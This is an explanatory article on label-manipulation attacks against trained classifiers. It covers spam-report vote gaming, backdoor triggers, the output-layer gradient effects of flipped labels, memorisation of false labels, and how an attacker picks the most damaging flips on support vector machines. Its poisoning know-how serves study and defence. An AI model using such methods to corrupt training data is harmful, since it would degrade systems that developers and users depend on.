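# Label manipulation attacks on trained classifiers and their effect on the output layer

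## Who controls the labels, and what an attacker wants from them

In a label manipulation attack, someone falsifies the labels that a classifier learns from. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malware and clean software. In supervised learning, developers collect examples, label each with its class, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs agree with the labels. The algorithm has no independent way to check the labels, so it fits incorrect labels the same way it fits correct ones.

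The simplest attack of this kind is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not their inputs. A spammer who clicks "not spam" on his own advertisements is flipping labels if the filter trains on those clicks.

### How a classifier learns from a label

A spam filter can be built as a small neural network with two classes. Each message enters as a list of numbers, such as word counts. The network's layers transform this list, and the last hidden layer outputs a shorter one, the feature vector h. Real feature vectors often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but in this example h has two, and h = (2, 1) for one spam message.

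The output layer turns h into one score per class, called a logit. It computes the logits as z = Wh + b, where W has a row of weights for each class and b has a bias for each class. Suppose h = (2, 1), the spam row is (0.5, 0), the legitimate row is (0, 0.5) and both biases are zero. Spam then scores 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1.0, and legitimate scores 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The margin of spam over legitimate is the difference between their logits, here 0.5. The filter classifies the message as spam if the margin is positive and as legitimate if it is negative.

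A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For this message the probabilities come to about 0.62 for spam and 0.38 for legitimate.

The label is first used in the loss, which measures how badly the network's output disagrees with it. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class y. If the label is "spam" and the network gives spam a probability of 0.62, the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. The loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1, and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

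Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient gives, for each weight and bias, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so W becomes W − η ∂L/∂W and b changes likewise, where the learning rate η is a small constant that scales the step. With η = 0.1, one step on the output layer widens this message's margin from 0.5 to about 0.95 and raises its spam probability from 0.62 to 0.72. If the same message had been labeled "legitimate", a step with the same learning rate would have reversed the prediction. In a full network, the step also adjusts the earlier layers, which produce h, and training repeats this over all the examples, typically many times.

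Much of the early research on label attacks used the support vector machine, a simpler classifier. In its basic form, it computes f(x) = w·x + b from a single weight vector w and a single bias b. The sign of f(x) determines the class, and the labels are y = +1 and y = −1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero when y f(x) is at least 1, which means the example is on the side of the boundary that matches its label, with a sufficient margin. A false label flips the sign of y, so the example pushes the boundary in the wrong direction.

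### Where labels come from

Large training sets need more labels than a developer can write, so other people supply them, often members of the public. Gmail is an early and well-described case. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Gmail tracked how much spam each sender's address or domain produced, based partly on automatic classification and partly on users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Mail from senders with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder. A second system, which inferred new filtering rules, also relied heavily on the clicks.

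Many users rarely or never submitted reports, which helps an attacker because a batch of dishonest reports makes up a larger share of the evidence when honest ones are scarce. Taylor and colleagues warned that even without an attacker, if fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies of it could end up in the training data labeled as legitimate mail.

Other services ask users for labels directly. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2015) gives the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that could ask users to validate its verdicts and then use their answers to update the classifier. The paper also mentions "crowdturfing" sites, which pay people to run spam campaigns on social networks. A classifier that detects these campaigns has to learn from data from those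 sites, which the people who run them can pollute.

Paid annotators write labels directly, so an organisation that outsources the work gives up some control over the labels. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe this loss of trustworthy human supervision as the root of the problem. They single out federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Each participant controls all the labels on their own device, but holds only a small part of the training set and does not know what data the others have.

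A label can also come from another program. Antivirus companies scan suspicious files with each other's products, and in 2009 a German computer magazine tested the effect of this practice. It had the security company Kaspersky add a false detection for one clean file, then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a website that runs files past many scanners. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, describes how the company repeated the test with more samples. Kaspersky made 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20. After ten days, up to 14 other companies detected the ten.

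Kaspersky itself attributed part of the result to aggressive heuristics in the other products. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the blog of the rival firm ESET, added that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had called them merely "suspicious". Both experiments showed verdicts passing from one product to the next with little checking, but neither measured the training of a classifier. People with malicious motives could use the same route. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that in 2012 an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused a number of false detections at several companies, including Kaspersky. Developers who use one language model to label training data for another similarly rely on another system's verdicts.

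### Falsified reports in practice

The best evidence that people manipulate labels in practice comes from webmail. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man and several companies over spam sent to Hotmail users. According to *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports the complaint's figure of up to 200,000 messages a day moved from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of the defendants then allegedly cited those statistics to Microsoft as proof that users wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it. These are a plaintiff's claims, but if they are true, at least part of the damage came from Microsoft's decision to unblock the mail and not from anything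 a filter had learned.

A year later, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reported a larger measurement, based on four months of voting data from a large webmail provider that the paper's summary does not name. Spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam from hijacked accounts, so that the addresses sending the spam could keep sending for longer. The researchers called this vote gaming. Their detection method, which grouped accounts by behaviour, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

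Gmail faced the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), writing from Google's side in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly flagged massive amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how far any of them shifted the filter. Bulk false reporting is therefore well documented, by two providers and by one study of a provider's records, but the harm it did to a trained classifier is much harder to establish. Most of what researchers know about that harm comes from experiments in which they flipped the labels themselves.

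### Aims, budget and knowledge

An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower overall accuracy. A competitor might want a spam filter to make so many mistakes that its users abandon it, an aim Xiao and colleagues liken to a denial of service. The natural measure of success is the drop in clean accuracy, the share of correct predictions on an untouched test set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this aim as "availability breakdown" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

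The webmail spammers had the narrower goal of getting their own mail into the inbox. This is a targeted attack, which aims to change predictions for one class or one chosen input. The source class is the one whose examples the attacker wants misclassified (here, spam), and the target class is the one he wants them assigned to (here, legitimate mail). He measures his results by the attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that receive the class he wants. He prefers not to lower clean accuracy, because a drop would give the operator a reason to investigate. Usage varies slightly: NIST reserves "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few chosen samples, while in many experiments the attack targets a whole class.

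A backdoor lets the attacker cause a wrong prediction on demand. The classifier behaves normally until an input contains a pattern he has chosen, called the trigger. In a spam filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the footer that sends any message containing it to the inbox. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because a clean test set does not contain the trigger. The attacker must also be able to place the trigger in the inputs he later submits, so NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

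Whatever the aim, the attacker can change only so many labels. The flip budget is that limit, given as a number or as a share of the training set. Xiao and colleagues build it into a formal definition of the indiscriminate attack. Let the training set have inputs x_1, …, x_n with true labels y_1, …, y_n. The attacker looks for false labels y′_1, …, y′_n that

- make the expected error of the classifier f′ as large as possible,
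- where f′ is whatever the training algorithm returns for the inputs x with the labels y′,
- and where y′_i differs from y_i for at most L of the n examples.

The second line makes the problem hard because the attacker has to train a classifier on the flipped labels to evaluate each candidate set of flips exactly. The number of candidate sets is very large even for small n and L.

This definition counts every flip equally against the attacker's budget. In practice, a spammer can vote only on messages that reach accounts he controls, and he pays for accounts and labour, not individual flips. Even without detecting false reports, a provider can limit how many labels he can flip. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples each user can contribute, so that a small group cannot supply a large part of the data. This is sensible, but an attacker with a million hijacked accounts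 can stay under the cap by spreading his votes across them.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's design and the training algorithm's settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond, perhaps, the trained model's answers to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For instance, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights, or may have data similar to the training data and use it to train a substitute model and plan which labels to flip.

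Xiao and colleagues assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of both the system and the data because, they say, they want to find out how bad the damage can get. That is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't predict what a spammer would achieve without Google's training set. Taylor and colleagues note that spammers regularly test whether their messages arrive, which gives them a crude form of query access.

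### Labels, inputs and models

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which covers any malicious change to training data. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify these attacks by whether they alter the labels, the inputs or both. Attacks that alter only the inputs are also called clean-label attacks. Most backdoor attacks alter both, by stamping a trigger on some training images and relabelling them as the target class, but Zhao and colleagues also list a method that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels.

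An attacker can poison a classifier through its inputs even when every label is true. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores messages by the words in them, with emails that contained many words from ordinary correspondence. The filter's owner correctly labelled those emails as spam, so the filter associated the ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Access to 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. In a label-flipping attack, by contrast, every input is genuine, so a check for strange or doctored inputs will find nothing. A flipped label can be detected, if at all, by its mismatch with an otherwise ordinary example.

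Two other kinds of attack leave the training data alone. In evasion, the attacker disguises a particular input after training, for instance by padding a scam with harmless text, and does not change the model. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model directly, through its weights or the code that trains it. An attacker with that much access doesn't need false labels, because he can edit the rows of W himself. Model poisoning is harder to separate from label manipulation in federated learning, where a participant can flip his own labels, tamper with the update he sends, or do both.

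### A short history

The theory came before the attacks. In 1988 Kearns and Li published work on learning from training examples that contain malicious errors (NIST lists it among the early evasion attacks, although it concerns training data). Practical poisoning began in computer security, where researchers attacked the automatic generation of worm signatures in 2006 and the SpamBayes spam filter in 2008. Attacks on support vector machines that change only the labels followed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) and *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012). The 2012 paper treated finding the most damaging flips under a given budget as an optimisation problem.

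Poisoning researchers turned to deep neural networks later in that decade, and in much of the work from those years that Goldblum and colleagues survey, the attacker perturbs images and leaves the labels unchanged. Zhao and colleagues point out that a deep network has enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without losing much performance on clean ones, which helps an attacker stay hidden. Large language models give attackers more points of entry because developers train them in several stages, from pre-training on bulk text to aligning their answers with human preferences, and the data at each stage may come from someone else.

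## How a false label changes the output layer

A label affects a network's training only through the vector of differences between the network's output probabilities and the label. This vector can be used to calculate exactly which output-layer weights one flipped label will change, and by how much.

### The gradient at the logits

For an example labelled c, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_c. Substituting the softmax formula for p_c gives

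L = −z_c + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of −z_c with respect to a logit z_k is −1 if k is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the logarithm is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. If y is a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class, the two derivatives add up to

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

The network computes p from the input and its current weights, without using the label. The label therefore enters the gradient only through y, and the chain rule carries p − y back to every parameter. If w_k is the row of W for class k, then

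- the gradient for that row is ∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h,
- the gradient for its bias is ∂L/∂b_k = p_k − y_k,
- and the gradient that passes back to the earlier layers is ∂L/∂h = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k.

If an attacker relabels the example from s to t, the probabilities stay the same, but y_s falls from 1 to 0 and y_t rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for row s changes by +h and the gradient for row t by −h, while the gradients for the other rows do not change. The gradient passed back to the earlier layers changes by w_s − w_t.

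A training step subtracts the gradient. Compared with a step on the correct label, the false label therefore moves row s by −ηh and row t by +ηh. It also adjusts the earlier layers to push h away from w_s and towards w_t.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive the same p − y expression and note that an attacker's gradients conflict with those of honest participants mainly in rows s and t. In *FL-Defender*, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022) write that the conflict is harder to see in earlier layers because it mixes there with many parameters unrelated to the attack.

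### One flipped label in numbers

Suppose a mail filter has three classes: spam (s), legitimate mail (t) and newsletters (u). Their weight rows are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and there are no biases. A spam message with h = (1, 2) gets the logits 2, 1 and 0, so the filter classifies it correctly, with a margin of 1 over legitimate mail. The table gives the gradient for each row under the true label and the false one.

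| Row | Probability | Gradient if labelled spam | Gradient if labelled legitimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.665 | (−0.33, −0.67) | (0.67, 1.33) | (1, 2) |
| Legitimate | 0.245 | (0.24, 0.49) | (−0.76, −1.51) | (−1, −2) |
| Newsletter | 0.090 | (0.09, 0.18) | (0.09, 0.18) | (0, 0) |

One training step on the output layer with the true label, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises the spam logit to 2.17 and lowers the legitimate logit to 0.88, widening the margin between them from 1 to about 1.29. A step with the false label instead gives logits of 1.67 and 1.38, a margin of about 0.29. The two margins differ by 2η‖h‖², or 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1, regardless of the probabilities. The message is still classified as spam after one step with the false label, but a second step reduces the margin to about −0.28 and changes the prediction to legitimate.

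The step also affects messages whose labels the attacker did not change. For another message with feature vector h′, the false label lowers the margin of spam over legitimate mail by 2η(h · h′), compared with a step using the correct label. This reduction is 0.6 for a message with features (1, 1) and zero for one with features (2, −1), which is at right angles to h. Flipped labels therefore do the most damage to inputs whose features resemble those of the flipped examples.

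The network's predicted probabilities affect how large a false label's gradient is compared with a true label's. If the network gives spam a probability of 0.99, the true label contributes a gradient of −0.01h to the spam row, while the false label contributes 0.99h. Once a network fits its true labels well, the false ones produce far larger gradients.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues measured this imbalance in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 10% of the training images false labels and trained ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network. The mislabelled images contributed about as much to the gradient's size as all the correctly labelled images combined. The average gradients of the two groups also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time the network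 was learning the false labels.

### From one label to a whole training set

These pushes add up over a training set. If an attacker relabels many examples of class s as t, row t receives all of their feature vectors. If the attacker instead spreads the same number of flips evenly over all the other classes, each of their rows receives only a fraction of the push, one ninth when there are ten classes.

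The long-run effect is easiest to see in an ideal learner, which has unlimited data and predicts the most probable label for each input. Let q be the true probability that a message is spam, in a filter with only two classes, and let the attacker relabel a randomly chosen share r of the spam as legitimate. Messages of this kind now carry the label "spam" with probability (1 − r)q. The ideal learner predicts spam only when this exceeds one half, so the condition becomes

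q > 1 / (2(1 − r))

Suppose an attacker randomly relabels a fraction r of the spam training messages as legitimate. This raises the threshold, which is the true probability of spam above which the trained classifier flags a message. With correct labels the threshold is 0.5. With r = 0.2 it is 0.625, so a message with a 62% chance of being spam reaches the inbox. At r = 0.5 the threshold reaches 1, and the classifier never predicts spam.

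This is a special case of a rule that *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) uses for false labels of any kind. Let E be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i has the label j. Multiplying Eᵀ by the vector of true class probabilities for an input gives the vector of its label probabilities.

Label noise is the general term for wrong labels, whatever their cause. Most experiments on it use evenly spread noise, in which a false label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. Suppose there are C classes and a share ρ of the labels is false. A class with true probability q_k then appears as the label with probability

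q_k (1 − ρC/(C − 1)) + ρ/(C − 1)

As long as ρ is below (C − 1)/C, the factor in brackets is positive, so the most probable class stays the most probable label and the ideal prediction does not change. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training a two-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its accuracy held up until the noise rate approached 90%, then dropped sharply.

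An attacker who flips labels in one direction needs to change far fewer of them. If the ten classes are equal in size, relabelling half of one class changes 5% of all labels, and just over half is enough for the ideal learner to stop predicting that class. Zhu and colleagues prove that evenly spread noise is the only kind that leaves the ideal prediction unchanged whatever the data look like. If every input clearly belongs to one class, the ideal prediction stays the same as long as the true label remains the most common one for each class. One-directional flips of less than half a class therefore mainly cause errors on ambiguous inputs, and a spam filter would still catch obvious spam.

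Evenly spread noise still makes learning harder when data are limited, because it multiplies the gap between the best class and the others by 1 − ρC/(C − 1). With ten classes (C = 10) and 40% noise (ρ = 0.4), this factor is about 0.56. Under Zhu and colleagues' error bound, the learner would need about 3.2 times as many examples to compensate.

Honest human mistakes are unevenly spread, and they harm networks more than synthetic noise does. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that, at the same noise rate on CIFAR-10, networks memorised human errors more easily than synthetic ones. Even so, human errors rarely make a wrong label more likely than the correct one for a given image. In the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10, about 40% are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the ideal prediction changes for at most about 4% of images.

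The p − y formula also shows how flipped labels shift the model's average predictions. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient for each bias sums to zero over the training set, so the average probability the model gives a class equals the share of examples with that label (provided the developer does not penalise large biases). If half the messages are spam and the attacker relabels a fifth of the spam as legitimate, 40% of the messages are still labelled spam, and the trained filter's average spam probability on that set is 0.40.

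### Memorising false labels

The ideal learner pools the labels of similar inputs, so the true labels outweigh a minority of false ones, but a large network doesn't have to pool them. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks could reach perfect training accuracy even on randomly shuffled labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) recount this result in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. As is usual, they call it memorisation when a network fits false labels in this way and so predicts new inputs less well.

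A gradient step on one example changes the logits of another in proportion to h · h′, the dot product of their feature vectors. If a flipped example's feature vector has a component at right angles to all the others, training can fit the false label along that component without changing the other examples' logits. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a linear model in high enough dimension has enough of these directions to memorise every false label, and argues that neural networks behave similarly.

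Networks usually learn to predict the true class first and memorise false labels later. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracked simple fully connected networks trained on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the networks still predicted the true class for 96% of the corrupted examples at the lowest noise rate and 83% at the highest. They had memorised at most 3% of the false labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the false labels. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then fell as memorisation increased. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found the same two stages in a two-layer convolutional network trained on synthetic data, where each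 label had a 10% chance of being flipped.

Early stopping, in which the developer ends training before the network has memorised much, is the obvious response, but networks do not always fit true labels before false ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks fitted the false labels first, both on modular arithmetic and on MNIST. The researchers used full-batch training, which computes each step from the whole training set at once, and attribute the result to the larger gradient that a false label can produce. The point at which test error is lowest also varies. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) gave random labels to some pictures of cats and dogs, and the deeper networks at the larger sizes made the fewest test errors after they had memorised all the random labels, so stopping early would have made them less accurate.

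A developer can also penalise memorising directly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds a second output head that predicts random labels, and penalises the network according to how accurate that head is. The experiment trained a vision transformer, another kind of image network, on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 10% label noise. A stronger penalty lowered training accuracy on the false labels, while accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. Test accuracy peaked at one of the strong penalty settings.

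These results are less reassuring about attacks than about accidental mislabeling. Random false labels form no consistent pattern, so early in training the true pattern is the only consistent one for the network to learn. If an attacker only relabels spam as legitimate mail, the false labels are consistent too, especially if the chosen messages look alike. A network may learn that pattern early, as it would any other.

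### Where the memorised labels sit

Baldock et al. and Stephenson et al. both argued in 2021 that networks memorise in their last few layers. Baldock et al. looked for the earliest layer at which the network's predicted label could already be inferred from an example's nearest neighbours. For mislabelled examples, that layer was near the end of the network.

Maini and colleagues tested this view on three networks, two ResNets and a vision transformer, with 10% of the labels false. In one experiment, they replaced the weights of a single layer in a fully trained network with an earlier copy, saved before the network had learned the false labels. Rewinding the final layers this way had little effect on the network's accuracy on the mislabelled examples. The layers that did matter varied between networks and were largely the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled examples.

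A stricter experiment reset one ResNet-9 layer to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled examples their false labels, although the retrained layer had never seen them, so the false label was already present in the features. The w_s − w_t term would produce this result by making the earlier layers move the example towards class t, so that even an output layer trained on correct labels assigned it to t. A layer may also fail to recover the false labels for reasons unrelated to memorising, so a failure doesn't show that the layer had memorised them. On MNIST, one layer recovered more than 70% of them partway through retraining but less than 10% by the end.

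The same researchers then switched off the most influential individual neurons until the prediction for a given training example changed. This took about 5 neurons on average for a mislabelled example and about 16 for a correctly labelled one, and in both cases the neurons were scattered over many layers. They also trained networks in which a reserved set of neurons was active only for particular examples. When they switched off the reserved neurons after training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the mislabelled images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, partly because some of those images were unusual and the network had memorised them too.

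Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, reach the apparently opposite conclusion that label noise mainly degrades the last layer. They compared networks by checking whether images that are close neighbours in one network's features are also close neighbours in another's. In large networks, moderate label noise left the hidden features nearly as informative as clean labels did. But two networks trained on the same false labels still disagreed in their logits, and the disagreement grew with the noise.

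Umar and colleagues measured the features of test images, whereas Maini and colleagues studied the mislabelled training images. A network can move a few training examples into the wrong class and leave the features of unseen images mostly intact. But when Umar and colleagues made all the labels random, the trained features were less informative than those of a network with random weights.

If the features of new inputs remain useful, replacing W alone should restore much of the lost accuracy. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this on networks that had memorised false labels. For each class, they calculated the main direction of the feature vectors with that label. They used these directions as the new rows of W and set the biases to zero. This method used only the corrupted labels and no further training, but it improved test accuracy in most cases. A new linear classifier trained on the same features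 with the cross-entropy loss usually did worse. They suggest that minimising the loss on corrupted labels may itself be the problem.

The repair failed on ResNet-18, the most modern design tested, and made the network worse at lower noise rates. The most useful information in ResNet-18 was in two early layers, which a new W cannot use because it receives only the final features. The evidence that the damage is mainly in the output layer therefore comes mostly from simpler networks.

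### The geometry of the last layer

When training continues after a network already fits its labels, the last layer tends towards a regular arrangement that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and called neural collapse. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, set out its parts:

- The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean and as far apart in angle as possible. Measured from the overall mean, the cosine between any two of them is −1/(C − 1), which for three classes is an angle of 120 degrees.
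- Each weight row w_k lines up with the mean of class k, so the output layer in effect picks the nearest class mean.

If a network collapses completely on a training set with flipped labels, its features cluster by assigned label, so a spam message labelled "legitimate" ends up at the same point as mail that is actually legitimate. Earlier work that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that large networks collapse even when every label is random. Tight clusters of training features are therefore no evidence that the labels are right. The collapse also makes false labels harder to find by looking at features.

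The damage is clearer on test inputs. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden layers to separate two classes from each of four image datasets, at label noise rates from 2.5% to 40%. They measured memorisation by how far the corrupted training examples had moved from the average test features of their true class, and they measured the spread of each class's test features relative to the distance between the classes. This spread increased with memorisation, roughly linearly at moderate levels. They attribute this to the network learning to separate near-identical inputs with different labels, which makes it worse at giving similar inputs similar features.

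This seems to conflict with the finding that hidden features survive label noise, but both may hold in the same network because the measures differ. A cluster can widen without much change in which images are neighbours.

The loss also affects how much a network memorises. Label smoothing uses soft labels, which move a small part of the probability to the other classes. With two classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The gradient is still p − y, but it reaches zero when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.95, at a margin of about 2.9. With an ordinary label, the gradient never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, label smoothing reduced memorising and improved test accuracy in almost every setting. The exceptions were on CIFAR-10 at very low noise rates.

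### Training only the output layer

Developers often take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, freeze it, and train only a new output layer, or linear head, on their own labels. False labels can then change the head's weights W and biases b but not the features, because the frozen layers don't update in response to the w_s − w_t signal.

Zhu and colleagues recommend fitting a linear head to features from a model trained without labels when the data are noisy. They tested this with features from the image model DINOv2 and human-labelled CIFAR images, treating every label as correct. On the set with about 40% wrong labels, test accuracy was 95.7%, close to the 96.3% of ProMix, the best specialised method they compared. On CIFAR-100 with noisy human labels, the linear head reached 83.2%, almost ten percentage points above the best competing method. A ResNet-50 trained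 end to end on noisy CIFAR labels lost accuracy steadily as the noise increased.

*LiLAW* (2025) compares a linear head with full fine-tuning, in which training adjusts every layer of the pretrained network. With 50% label noise on the image set CIFAR-100-M, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.7% for the linear head and from 74.9% to 46.3% for full fine-tuning, whose result also varied widely between runs. Language models may follow a similar pattern. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which methods that train only a few parameters were generally more robust to 20% to 60% noise than full fine-tuning.

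Freezing the features does not by itself prevent label noise from reducing accuracy. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear heads on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using features from three pretrained networks. With 40% evenly spread label noise and a default setting for the penalty on large weights, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 49.0% on EfficientNet-B0 features and from 82.6% to 64.0% on ResNet-18 features.

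The cause is again the spare directions. EfficientNet-B0 gives each image 1,280 features, but 40 directions held almost 99% of the measured differences between class averages. The rest did little to separate the classes, and training could use them to fit false labels. When Wang and Zhang kept only about 60 directions, accuracy returned to 85.0%. Choosing a better weight penalty worked at least as well. When they chose it using 1,000 correctly labelled images set aside for that purpose, the head reached 85.9% without discarding any directions. Zhu and colleagues also tuned their linear heads, using only the noisy labels. That tuning may partly explain why false labels harmed them so little.

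A weight penalty limits memorising, but it does not undo the effect of flipping labels in one direction. The threshold of 0.625 applies to a learner that memorises nothing and has unlimited data, so a well-tuned head on frozen features will still tend towards that threshold if an attacker relabels a fifth of the spam. Wang and Zhang spread their false labels evenly, and the main tests by Zhu and colleagues used even noise and honest human mistakes, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a linear head would perform when an attacker chooses the direction of the flips.

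## Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who chooses carefully which labels to flip needs fewer flips than one who flips labels at random. In the most detailed comparison, on support vector machines, a careful attacker needed about a third fewer flips to make one type of machine useless, and less than half as many for another. Finding the best set of flips is impractical even for a few hundred examples, so researchers have developed shortcuts. Most assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm.

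### Two nested problems

The search for the L most damaging flips is one optimisation problem that contains another. The inner problem is ordinary training on the flipped labels y′, and the outer problem is the choice of y′. With ℓ for the loss, the attacker

- maximises Σ_j ℓ(y_j, f′(x_j)) over every y′ with at most L flips,
- where f′ is the classifier f that minimises Σ_i ℓ(y′_i, f(x_i)) plus a penalty on complicated classifiers.

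Papers differ in which examples they use for the first sum. The 2012 attack by Xiao and colleagues uses a test set, while the 2015 paper by Xiao and colleagues uses the training inputs with their original labels. The choice makes little difference to how hard the problem is.

The best set of flips is hard to find because each flip moves the boundary between the classes, which changes how much damage every other flip does. An attacker who ranks all the examples once, using the current classifier, and flips the top L ignores this interaction. To be certain of the best set, he would have to train a classifier for every combination. The 2012 team tried this for 20 flips among 300 examples, which allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

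A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The 2012 paper cites an earlier proof that even the simplest linear problems with this two-level structure are NP-hard. The 2015 paper describes the support vector machine version as an NP-hard subset-selection problem that includes training the machine.

Choosing which labels to flip can be much easier when the attacker wants to change the prediction for only one input. If that prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the training labels, the effect of each flip doesn't depend on the others. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that the attacker can then find the fewest flips needed by sorting them by effect.

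### How a support vector machine uses its labels

Training a linear support vector machine, f(x) = w·x + b, means choosing w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

The points where f(x) equals +1 and −1 form the edges of a strip 2/‖w‖ wide, with the decision boundary down the middle. This width is the machine's margin, which is different from the margin between two logits. The first term of the formula favours a wide strip, and the second penalises examples that lie inside it or on the wrong side. The constant C sets the balance between them. With a large C, training prioritises fitting nearly every label, even if this leaves a narrow strip.

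The solution is a weighted sum of the training examples, w = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i, in which every weight α_i lies between 0 and C:

- An example on the correct side and outside the strip has α_i = 0.
- An example exactly on the edge of the strip can have any weight from 0 to C.
- An example inside the strip or on the wrong side has α_i = C.

The examples with weights above zero are the support vectors. Deleting any other example leaves the boundary where it was.

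The machine can also draw curved boundaries by replacing the dot product with a similarity function called a kernel, K, so that f(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b. The attacks below use either the linear kernel, which is the dot product, or the RBF kernel, K(x_i, x) = exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²). The RBF kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, so each example mainly affects predictions for nearby inputs.

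### Why confident examples make good flips

For a support vector machine, the most damaging labels to flip are usually those of the examples it classifies correctly with the most confidence, rather than those of examples close to the boundary, even though a small shift in the boundary could change many predictions there.

Suppose w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so f(x) is the first coordinate of x. A positive example at (4, 0) is far outside the strip and has a weight of zero. If the attacker flips its label, its hinge loss jumps from 0 to 5. Assuming its weight rises to C, it adds −C(4, 0) to w. A positive example at (0.2, 0) is inside the strip, so it already contributes C(0.2, 0), and a flip turns this into −C(0.2, 0). Before the other examples' weights readjust, flipping the distant example therefore shifts w by 4C, while flipping the nearby one shifts it by 0.4C.

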